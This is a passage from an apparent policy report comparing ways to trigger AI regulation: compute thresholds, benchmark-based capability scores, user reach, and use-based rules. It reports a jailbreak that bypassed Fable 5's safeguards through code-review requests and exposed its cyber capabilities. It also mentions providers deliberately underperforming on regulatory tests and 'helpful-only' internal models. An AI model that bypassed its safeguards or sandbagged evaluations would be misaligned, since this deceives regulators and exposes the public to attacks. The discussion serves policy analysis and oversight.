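Her doubts about prediction are a weaker objection to using a threshold as a filter. A filter requires only that models above the threshold be more likely than those below it to have abilities such as writing malicious code. Regulators don't have to forecast that a model trained with 10^25 operations will have such abilities. Uncertainty about what a larger model will do is even a reason to test it. But a regulator who cannot predict when an ability will appear also cannot know that the threshold is low enough, or that models just below it are safe.

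In its guidelines, the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most appropriate one at present, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

### Capability and harm

Even a perfect measure of capability would be a poor predictor of some kinds of harm. Models far below either threshold produce toxic text and memorise rare details from their training data, which can expose private information, though Hooker accepts that larger models tend to do both more. Cohere adds that risk depends on the contents of the training data, the setting in which people use a model and the developer's safety work. A model that searches a historical archive can do less damage than a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes. Two models with the same FLOP count can also differ greatly in risk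 if only one has had safety training.

Van der Geest, of the human-rights organisation ARTICLE 19, gives the most concrete example of this objection. The Dutch tax agency looked for benefits fraud with a fairly simple algorithm that analysed dual nationality and income, among other attributes. It wrongly flagged many people from minorities and low-income families, and the consequences included unjust debt collection, the separation of families and suicides. Van der Geest also imagines a small language model that screens asylum applications and leads officials to refuse protection on biased grounds. In both cases the harm depends on an institution's power over people and how much it trusts the software, so training compute is nearly irrelevant.

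These examples are a good argument against using compute as the trigger for all AI regulation, but Heim and Koessler do not propose that. The AI Act's rules for particular uses cover software for benefits decisions and asylum applications, whatever model it uses, so abolishing the 10^25 presumption would not give anyone in van der Geest's examples more protection. Her objection is stronger in a country that has a compute threshold but no comparable rules for particular uses.

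The argument that size is a poor guide to risk also has some force within the EU's systemic-risk category, since the European Commission counts risks to fundamental rights as systemic. Compute may help a regulator find models that could assist a sophisticated cyberattack, but it is much less useful for finding the models most likely to discriminate, because a widely used model of modest ability could discriminate on a large scale.

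Deliberate misuse of small models can also be cheap. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates how much compute an attacker would need to run disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, broke historical campaigns into tasks such as writing posts and generating images. He then measured the computation for each task on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and varied the assumptions in repeated simulations. Ten of these chips, available second-hand for a few thousand dollars, provided more compute than the upper estimate for every campaign. One simulation matched the scale of an automated campaign around the Brexit vote, with 50,000 to 100,000 posts.

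The simulations show that such campaigns are affordable, but not that they would succeed. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size can carry them out, but he cites experiments that make it plausible. In one, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were as politically persuasive as many larger ones. In another, people identified faces generated by a model with under a billion parameters only about 60 percent of the time, slightly better than chance.

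Lowering the threshold enough to catch these models would also catch many harmless ones. A 30-billion-parameter model would reach 10^25 FLOP only after training on about 56 trillion tokens. To catch a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the EU would have to lower its threshold about sixteenfold. Puri found a similar problem with limits on access to computing power. Ordinary work such as protein-structure prediction and call-centre transcription took more compute than the campaigns did, so limits strict enough to stop the attackers would also stop researchers and businesses.

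Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the thresholds are meant for rarer and more severe harms. This is a reasonable reply for fraud and disinformation, since other laws already apply and an evaluation by the developer would not remove copies of a model that attackers had downloaded. It is less convincing for biological models, because biological harm is one of the main reasons governments worry about advanced AI.

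A narrow biological model learns from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. It may help a user design biological material even if it can't answer a simple question in English. Such models generally need much less compute than large language models, so one could be dangerous at a scale that would be unremarkable for a chatbot. Biden's order therefore set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But Hooker reports that the protein model xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded this threshold by a factor of six without appearing to pose a clearly different risk from earlier models. So even a threshold designed for biology could cover models with no evident added risk, and being below it didn't mean a model was safe.

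A model that handles only protein sequences is unlikely to count as general-purpose under EU rules, so it would remain outside the systemic-risk category however much compute its developer used. *Frontier AI Auditing* also excludes narrow systems from its definition of frontier AI, but suggests that regulators could add separate thresholds for particular areas of risk. A general compute filter cannot address these specific risks, so its supporters need a second rule for biological models.

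*The LLM Mirage* (2026), which is about controls on the military use of AI, warns that officials may come to treat a threshold's division between regulated and unregulated systems as if it were the risk itself. Cohere similarly fears that companies will move safety staff from known harms such as bias to requirements based on hypothetical ones. Neither work measures how often this happens. But the danger is real enough that regulators can't just call a threshold a filter and must also look for harm among the models it leaves out.

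### Staying below the threshold

A fixed threshold gives developers a reason to stop just below it. Hooker cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Cohere suggests that a developer might limit training compute and improve the model by other means. Van der Geest makes the same argument, but none of the three names a company that has done this.

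Heim and Koessler's reply, that a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, is stronger when the developer has to make a larger cut. Suppose prediction error falls with the 0.05 power of compute, roughly what early scaling research found. A company that reduces a planned run from 1.1 × 10^25 to 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP would avoid the Article 55 duties while raising its model's error by less than 1 percent. A company that cuts a run from 10^26 to just under 10^25 FLOP would raise the error by about 12 percent and would probably fall behind its competitors.

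The incentive is therefore strongest for models near the threshold and weak for the largest ones. The permitted error of up to 30 percent adds uncertainty in the same range, since an honest estimate for a run of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could come out slightly below 10^25. The threshold can still work as a filter if it misses some of these models, because models just above it are not usually the most capable of their time, and the Commission can still designate one that causes concern.

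Other ways of avoiding a threshold require the developer to give up less. Under Biden's order, a developer could avoid the 10^23 threshold for biological models by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. The general threshold, a thousand times higher, would then apply. Galactica 120B, a model trained largely on scientific text, could already work with biological sequences although they were not its main training data. A developer could also train less and have the finished model do more computation for each answer, at inference. *Beyond Training* finds that no existing compute-threshold regime attaches a duty to inference. The filter argument offers little help here, because the developer can stay below the threshold without giving up the capability that concerns the regulator.

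### Hooker's alternatives

Hooker would keep compute as a measure, but she wants standard rules for counting it, a threshold that moves automatically, and an index that combines compute with other indicators. Her position is closer to Heim and Koessler's than the dispute suggests, since they also call for research on combining compute with capability tests or user numbers. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) nevertheless puts them on opposite sides, as evidence that scientists have not agreed on whether to use compute thresholds at all.

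Hooker's moving threshold would select roughly the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models. She compares it to the EU's measure of poverty risk, which is set at 60 percent of median income and so rises as people become richer. Models would be ranked only against similar ones, so a biological model would not escape scrutiny just because language models use more compute. The ranking would use an index of tests for risks that a government had named, such as help with biological weapons, and perhaps a measure of general performance. Hooker adds that a steady supply of models to examine would help new government safety institutes build their skills.

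Selecting the top 5 to 10 percent of models would adjust to technical progress without a new law, but the rule would need to define carefully which models count. Puri's leaderboard data covered more than 5,000 models, so the rule would select at least 250 to 500 of them, many more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues wanted regulators to examine. If hobbyists uploaded another 5,000 weak models, the number selected would roughly double although the danger had not changed. The rule would also select the same share of models whether all were harmless or many were dangerous.

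The index would address the gap between compute and harm better than any single number could, but it would lose much of the early warning that makes compute attractive. Before training, a developer cannot know how its model will score on a test of biological knowledge, or how many competitors will score higher that year.

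## Tested capability as the trigger

A rule based on test results gives up the early warning that a compute count provides, but it measures something closer to the danger. The EU AI Act already contains such a rule in outline, since Article 51 starts from high-impact capabilities and uses compute only as a reason to presume that a model has them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that the article leaves technical experts to decide what "high-impact capabilities" covers. Proposals for filling that gap differ on whether to test general ability or particular dangerous abilities, and on whether the threshold should stay fixed or rise with the best models.

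### A score for general capability

The most detailed proposal is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), one of the six expert studies that the Joint Research Centre released in October 2025. It combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one score. Under the proposal, a model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as well as a reference model chosen by the regulator. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

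The regulator first picks the benchmarks, which should be public, widely accepted and varied. A benchmark drops out once the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum, because their scores are then too close to distinguish them. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that running a benchmark should take no more than about $1,000 and three days of one skilled person's time. They propose six benchmarks but use four in their worked example: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (difficult mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The other two test whether a model can do longer software and machine-learning jobs on its own.

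The next step is to weight the benchmarks, using a statistical method called principal components analysis. The regulator draws up a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It subtracts each column's average and divides by the column's spread, which puts easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale. The analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this sum, the first principal component, serves as a measure of general ability. In a table of 33 models from February 2025, it accounted for 69 percent of the variation. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula was:

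S = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

Here S is the score, M is the result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval.

Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as an arbitrary reference. It scored 0.99, so that became the line.

To save money, they would run the tests in stages. A model that gets less than 65 percent on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing. The next screen is 40 percent on GPQA-diamond and 45 percent on MATH-level-5, and only models that pass it go on to the remaining benchmarks and the full score. Three invented models show how the procedure works:

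| Invented model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 2.17 | High-impact |
| Coding model | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.79 | Passes the screens, falls below the line |
| Mathematics model | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.62 | Drops out at the first screen |

The coding model beats GPT-4o at programming but not overall. Even a perfect HumanEval result would raise its score only to 0.84. The mathematics model is well above the line, but it misses the first screen by one percentage point, so nobody would find out. All nine real models at or above the line in the February 2025 table would have passed every screen. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the percentages as illustrative.

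The weights matter little because, once the benchmarks are on a common scale, each contributes between 23 and 26 percent of the total. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore offer a simpler version that averages the results, and they recommend it to a regulator that wants a rule most people can understand. On a plain average, GPT-4o gets 0.64 and the three invented models get 0.75, 0.63 and 0.70, so the simpler score puts each model on the same side of the line as the weighted score does.

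The capability score can disagree with a compute threshold. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times the EU's 10^25 FLOP, so the compute presumption covers it, but it scored 0.52 and fell below the capability line. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, scored 1.83, above the line, but the compute presumption leaves it out. Its developer reported using 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

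### Setting and moving the line

Which models are covered depends mostly on the choice of reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that by July 2025 a more realistic reference would have been OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Their table includes o1-preview, an early version of o1, with a score of 2.79. A threshold at that score would have covered two of the 33 models instead of nine, and none of the three invented ones. The formula cannot determine which threshold is right, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the enforcement authority as a matter of law, policy and risk.

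They want the authority to review the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. The review would keep the category consistent with the Act's definition, which refers to the most advanced models. It would also remove some models from the category because competitors had improved, even though the removed models' capabilities had not changed.

Rankings based on the score are fairly stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed MMLU-Pro from the calculation, about 96 percent of all pairs of models stayed in the same order. Classification near the line is less stable. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral AI, scored 0.94, just below the GPT-4o line. Four more correct answers on the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond would have closed the gap. Test procedure can also distort rankings. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, finished third from last because it kept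 running out of tokens before submitting an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and call their table a proof of concept.

To stop providers from deliberately doing badly on the tests, Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions and use the regulator's result if the regulator got a higher score with the same method. They also expect reputation to discourage cheating, since customers would take a low score as a sign that the model is weak, but this works only if customers see the same score as the regulator.

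At the suggested limits, running all six benchmarks would cost about $6,000 and take 18 working days. This weakens the argument that start-ups could not afford a rule requiring every model to be tested. But the benchmarks measure only general ability, so a regulator would still need other tests to learn whether a model can help somebody make a weapon.

### Adding tests for particular dangers

In a companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) argues that a model can be dangerous in one respect even if its general capability is far below that of the best models. He proposes a "dual trigger" that combines general capability with results on safety benchmarks. The benchmarks would cover the four dangers named in the EU's Code of Practice: cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm.

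Vanschoren thinks tests for cyberattacks are fairly mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. He leaves it to a group of experts from several disciplines to set the pass marks.

Some safety benchmarks test whether a model can do something harmful, such as attack a computer system, and others test whether it tends to do harm when asked. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests tendency. It uses prompts designed to elicit dangerous or illegal answers, and many models fail on more than 10 percent of them. A developer can improve that result by training the model to refuse, but the model keeps the underlying ability, and a user who gets around the refusals can still use it. A trigger based on tendency therefore rewards good safeguards, while one based on ability covers a capable model regardless of its safeguards.

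Vanschoren doesn't make clear whether a model must be both highly capable and prone to harm to meet the dual trigger, or whether either is enough. Requiring both would cover fewer models than the capability score alone, while accepting either would cover more. Only the second reading fits his reason for adding safety benchmarks, which is to catch dangerous models of modest general ability.

His plan for saving money works against that aim. All general-purpose models would take cheap capability tests and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. The more expensive safety tests would go only to models that passed the capability threshold or that somebody meant to use in a sensitive field such as medicine or critical infrastructure. Suppose the invented coding model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, but its general score is below the threshold and its developer sells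 it as an ordinary programming assistant. The quick tests don't cover cyberattacks, so nobody would have to test the model for its most dangerous skill. A cheap cyber test for every model would close this gap, and since that field is the most mature, it seems the easiest place to start.

### Definitions that follow the leaders

Some definitions compare a model with the best existing models instead of using a score. When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, they defined frontier models as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Taken literally, this definition would cover only a model more capable than every other, and only until a better one appeared. The EU's "match or exceed" wording also covers models that equal the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and includes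 every general-purpose model no more than a year behind the state of the art.

To apply the one-year rule, a regulator would look up the best result from twelve months earlier and include every model that now at least equals it. Suppose the best model a year ago scored 2.0 on the Hobbhahn scale and the best today scores 3.5. The invented general model, at 2.17, is a frontier model today. In a year, the threshold will be 3.5 and the model will no longer qualify. The rule needs no new legislation to keep up with progress, but someone has to maintain comparable scores from year to year, which is difficult when regulators replace benchmarks every six months. The rule must also specify whether the state of the art includes models that companies use internally but have not released.

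A capability threshold that rises with the leading models keeps the regulated group fairly small, and it suits rules meant to examine unfamiliar abilities when they first appear. It works less well for rules against a known danger, which need a fixed threshold. A model that could help an attacker with a pathogen last year can still do so after its competitors have moved ahead.

Some American proposals try to combine the two. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the 10^26 threshold in American law. She cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She wants Congress to direct the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to define frontier AI by the capabilities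 relevant to catastrophic risk. The center would consult the industry and update the definition regularly.

Maldonado's proposal would put a named public office in charge and tie the definition to the harms the laws address, which she describes as mass casualties and damage in the billions of dollars. She does not specify the tests or how often the office should revise them. She also wants the category to stay relatively small, which may conflict with basing it on dangerous capabilities. If 200 models could help plan a mass-casualty attack, a definition based on that ability would have to include all of them. The office could keep the number down only by raising the threshold for reasons unrelated to danger.

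### Danger levels in company frameworks

AI companies already use fixed capability thresholds in their own safety policies. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that these are the most common kind of threshold in such policies. A typical threshold is the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The Forum regards capability thresholds as a compromise, because capability is more closely related to risk than compute is and easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe. Meta's policy of February 2025 instead starts with outcomes that the company considers intolerable and scenarios that could produce them. Its testers then assess whether a model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios.

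The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels for each danger it tracks. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented new ones. At High, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before release, and at Critical it needs them during development as well.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level. Because of this finding, the version it began releasing two days later refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI kept the full capabilities for a small group of testers.

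OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, judged that Astra met it and chose the safeguards. That judgment restricted its own product, so self-assessment isn't always lenient. But another company may set a different threshold, and Vanschoren notes that the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI lack common standards. The Forum itself listed as an open question how developers should determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

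Outside auditors could check these judgements without a government having to make them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of audit. It recommends the first, which reflects the best current practice, for frontier developers in general. It recommends the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. At that level, auditors would have more access to confidential information and rely less on the company's word. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. The fourth would rule out serious deception by the company.

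### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026 the American government issued an export-control order against two models over their capabilities, though it had published no threshold. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a limited group. As Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains, they are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards. The law firm calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

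On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either model. This included foreign nationals living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it cut off access for all users.

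Public accounts of the reason differ. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which consisted of asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describe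 a more serious jailbreak. They say another American company had warned officials that the jailbreak gave access to the model's full cyber capabilities, including finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working attack code.

The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, under which the department can tell a company it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the second ground an odd choice, since the section concerns a defined set of users while the order covered every foreigner.

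The law firm Mayer Brown says the letter is new in other ways. The regulations control "technology" that is required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter doesn't identify that item. The letter also treats remote use of a model as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority.

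On 18 June four members of Congress asked the department for the standards, criteria and evidence behind the decision. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether other available models had the same capability, whether officials had tested every model against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 act. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

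On 26 June, the department exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and four days later it withdrew all the controls. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to an evaluation of the diversion risks that the models "now presented". DW reported that Anthropic had agreed before the withdrawal to detect and address security risks proactively, among other things.

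A published capability threshold would have made Anthropic's main objection easier to test. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, a threshold set at that ability would have applied to both companies. If Fable 5 could do much more, the government could have cited the test results. The threshold would also have needed to specify whether to test models with their safeguards on or off, because the dispute was about what Fable 5 could do after someone bypassed them.

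Officials could publish the standard and still act faster than a rule-making procedure allows and keep details of an attack method secret, both of which are reasonable aims. The members of Congress offered to hear the evidence in a classified session. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warns that without broader safety rules the department may have no tool except private, one-off orders, which leave the industry and the public guessing at the threat. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest, accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Mayer Brown suggests that once the department has identified the technical features that concern it, it could use its existing rules to publish them as a temporary entry in its list of controlled items, so that every developer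 would know what was controlled.

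## Deployment, reach and use as triggers

Compute counts and test scores describe a model on its own. A law can instead depend on whether the developer has released the model, how many people use it, or what they use it for. Writers often call all three "deployment", but they serve different purposes. Release usually determines when a developer's duties begin. The number of users measures how much a model matters. A rule about use applies to an activity, such as hiring or lending, whatever software carries it out.

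Triggers based on release, number of users and type of use can cover different models. A bank's small model for scoring loan applications would fall under a rule on lending, even if the bank never releases it and only fifty employees use it. A recipe chatbot with ten million users would meet a release test and a user test, though nobody uses it for anything sensitive. An AI company that keeps its best coding model for its own engineers might meet none of these tests, even if that model is more capable than anything on sale.

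### Counting a model's users

The AI Act refers to a model's reach several times without defining it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another of the Joint Research Centre's six expert studies, defines it as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes somebody who types a question into a chatbot, but not somebody who reads an article the chatbot wrote or whose email a model filters for spam. If indirect exposure counted, nearly every internet user would be within reach of every major model.

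The study covers only risks that would disappear if few people used the model. These are mostly shared biases. A chatbot might argue against AI regulation whenever the subject comes up, use gender stereotypes in stories, treat American customs as the norm, or give misleading answers about climate change. Each conversation does little harm. But if a model's slant changes the vote of one user in 200, it changes 50 votes among 10,000 users and 100,000 among 20 million, all in the same direction. If the same people used twenty models with different slants, some of the effects would cancel out.

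A model doesn't have to be advanced to cause this kind of harm. Röttger and colleagues expect such harms to be less severe than the catastrophes people fear from the most capable models, but think the harms are almost certainly happening already through ordinary use.

Only the companies that host a model can count its users. Röttger and colleagues reject public figures such as downloads and web searches because they do not show how many people in the EU used a model in a given month. Surveys do not work either, because the AI Act's systemic-risk rules apply to models, and people know that they use ChatGPT but often not which model answers them.

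They therefore propose that hosts send the regulator three monthly figures for each model:

- registered users of a website or app;
- internet addresses of unregistered users;
- users of an API, the interface through which other software sends requests to the model.

A person would count only after making more than a set number of requests, so that one-off visits don't inflate the total.

The number of API users alone can be far too low a measure of a model's reach. For example, an open model might reach people through three companies. A chatbot site has 1.8 million registered users and 400,000 unregistered ones. A cloud company has 6,000 API users, one of which is a translation app with 900,000 users. The cloud company sees only its 6,000 customers, but a regulator adding up all the reports would find about 3.1 million users. Some people will be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues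 expect the effect to be negligible.

The proposal has two thresholds. A host would have to report once its models together had enough users, probably some thousands, and this requirement might cover hundreds of companies. The regulator would treat a model's reach as relevant to systemic risk only at a much higher total, perhaps in the millions. Röttger and colleagues do not set either number because almost no public data exist, and they suggest collecting reports for several months first. They leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports. Without that power, the scheme would depend on voluntary cooperation or a new law.

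### How the user thresholds compare

The EU's AI Act (in Annex XIII) and Digital Services Act already contain user thresholds that look similar but count different things.

| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XIII | Registered business users in the EU with access to the model | 10,000 | A presumption of high market impact, which the Commission weighs with other criteria |
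| Proposal by Röttger and colleagues | People who interact directly with one model in a month | Probably millions | One factor in assessing systemic risk |
| Digital Services Act | Monthly users of a platform in the EU | 45 million | Duties to assess and reduce the platform's systemic risks |

The Annex XIII threshold of 10,000 business users is hard to convert into a number of people reached. If each business used a model to serve 20 customers, the model would reach 200,000 people. If each served 5,000, the model would reach 50 million, which is above the Digital Services Act's threshold. Businesses count as soon as they have access, so the total may include some that never use the model. The advantage is that a provider can count these businesses from its customer list.

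The threshold of 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population, applies to a service, which may use several models. Suppose a chatbot has 60 million monthly users in the EU, divided equally among three models. The service exceeds the threshold, though each model has only 20 million users. A regulator concerned about the chatbot's overall influence would count the service's users, but one looking for bias in a particular model would need the figure for each model.

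It is doubtful whether reach alone can put a model in the systemic-risk category. Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which suggests that popularity isn't enough. Recital 111, however, treats high-impact capabilities and a significant market impact through reach as alternatives. Röttger and colleagues cite both passages and consider a reach criterion legally feasible. But the provider of a popular model without high-impact capabilities would have a decent argument against classification, because the article carries more legal weight than the recital.

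The duties would also fit a widely used but mediocre model badly. Röttger and colleagues checked them against the third draft of the Code of Practice, which treated bias and threats to democratic processes as secondary concerns. A provider could include tests for bias in its risk report, but it would also have to protect the model's parameters from theft, even though a thief would gain little from them. The researchers warn that a reach trigger could burden more companies, stretch the regulator's expertise and draw attention away from the most capable models. A separate, lighter set of duties for widely used models would avoid most of these problems.

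A user count is available only after release. This delay is a serious problem for a model that could help with a biological weapon, because a single user might be enough to cause the harm. It matters little for bias, because that harm builds up over months of use.

### Regulating what people do with AI

The case for regulating use is that the same model can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. The AI Act applies this approach to finished systems. Its bans on practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work have applied since February 2025. But according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the heaviest duties for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing will start only on 2 December 2027, because an amendment of July 2026 postponed them. Those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices follow in August 2028. Protections for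 job applicants and people who claim benefits will therefore start more than two years after the first duties for providers of general-purpose models.

Some supporters of a use-based approach see little need for AI laws of any kind. The Cato Institute, a libertarian American think tank, points out that laws against fraud and discrimination apply whether or not the offender used AI. FINRA, the American financial industry's self-regulatory body, issued a notice on AI that created no new duties and referred firms to existing rules. In 2023 Rohit Chopra, then head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said there was no AI exemption to existing law. Courts have also used ordinary rules of professional conduct to punish lawyers whose filings cited cases that a chatbot had invented.

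This position matters in the American debate over whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. Under the proposals Cato discusses, a state could not enforce a law whose primary purpose is to regulate AI, but it could still pass general laws on privacy, fraud or discrimination. The proposals would presumably block a state's compute threshold but allow a ban on discriminatory hiring by any method.

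Cato concedes that old rules can fit new technology badly. The Department of Transportation has considered changing vehicle rules that impede self-driving cars, and an overzealous agency could stretch its existing powers to block useful products. Cato suggests regulatory sandboxes, in which an authority relaxes some rules for a limited time and observes the results. Its examples are mostly harms that a court or agency can address afterwards, so they are less useful for deciding how to handle harms too large for later punishment to be an adequate remedy.

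### Where the older tools fail

Even for ordinary harms, regulators need ways to test software and hold someone responsible for it. They developed many of these tools for task-specific AI, such as a program that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why several of them work poorly on general-purpose models.

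A general-purpose model is harder to audit than a model built for one task. The developer of a loan model can set aside 2,000 past loans before training, have the finished model predict which borrowers repaid, and compare the predictions with what happened. An auditor can calculate the error rate for each ethnic group, and a second auditor with the same data should get the same result. A general-purpose model has no single task, and often there is no correct answer to compare its output with. Auditors use benchmarks instead, but these may not resemble the work that customers give the model. A customer can also change the model's behaviour a great deal with different instructions or a little extra training. An audit of the underlying model therefore reveals little about a loan product later built on it.

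Disclosure rules have a similar problem. A New Mexico bill would require developers to disclose the factors in the data that a system uses to produce its output. A lender can list factors such as income and repayment history, but the developer of a language model trained on trillions of words has no comparable list.

Responsibility is also harder to assign for a general-purpose model. The developer of a loan model often works with the bank and can foresee how a mistake would hurt a borrower, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that a bank is using it. Courts are reluctant to hold people liable for harm they could not foresee. American product law normally holds the supplier of a part liable if the part itself was defective. But a company that adapts a model changes the part, so a court would have to work out which behaviour came from the original developer and which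 from the adaptation.

Wang and colleagues still conclude that regulators should generally target uses and consequences. They argue that model-level rules end up relying on properties such as compute because a model's many uses have little else in common. Rules that target a technique also encourage people to switch to a different one. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted one method of altering DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be just as risky.

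Some supporters of use-based regulation would allow technical triggers as a last resort, on three conditions. A rule about uses must be impractical for the risk, the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the trigger's benefits must outweigh its costs. A compute threshold could meet the first condition for biological weapons, since a penalty after an attack comes too late. It would fail that condition for biased hiring, because a regulator can supervise employers directly. Under this test, the EU's compute presumption is easier to justify for the duties on weapons and cyberattacks than for those on discrimination.

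The last resort does not have to be a rule about AI either. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information. Wang and colleagues advise regulators to find the steps that still obstruct an attacker, such as screening orders for biological materials, and then ask whether AI could weaken them. A model would weaken such screening if it found a way to use uncontrolled ingredients, but not if it only explained the literature.

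Another objection to regulating AI by use is that some safety work can't be left to the organisations using a model. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) lists tasks for which only the developer of an advanced model could take primary responsibility, including checking its training data for security problems and making it resistant to manipulation. A hospital that rents a model can check whether it summarises patients' notes correctly, but cannot inspect its training data. Ball concludes that use-based regulation can easily become burdensome and that even a good version is insufficient for the most advanced AI. He prefers to regulate the companies that develop it.

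### Incidents before release

Product safety laws usually begin to apply when a company puts a product on the market, since that is when customers can get hurt. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that AI laws have inherited this assumption, although an AI company can do a great deal with a model before selling it. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 for six months before its public release.

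The models a company uses internally can be riskier than the versions it sells. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which researchers train to comply with any request. Companies may also let internal models run programs, change code or start training other models on their servers, which they would not allow a customer's chatbot to do.

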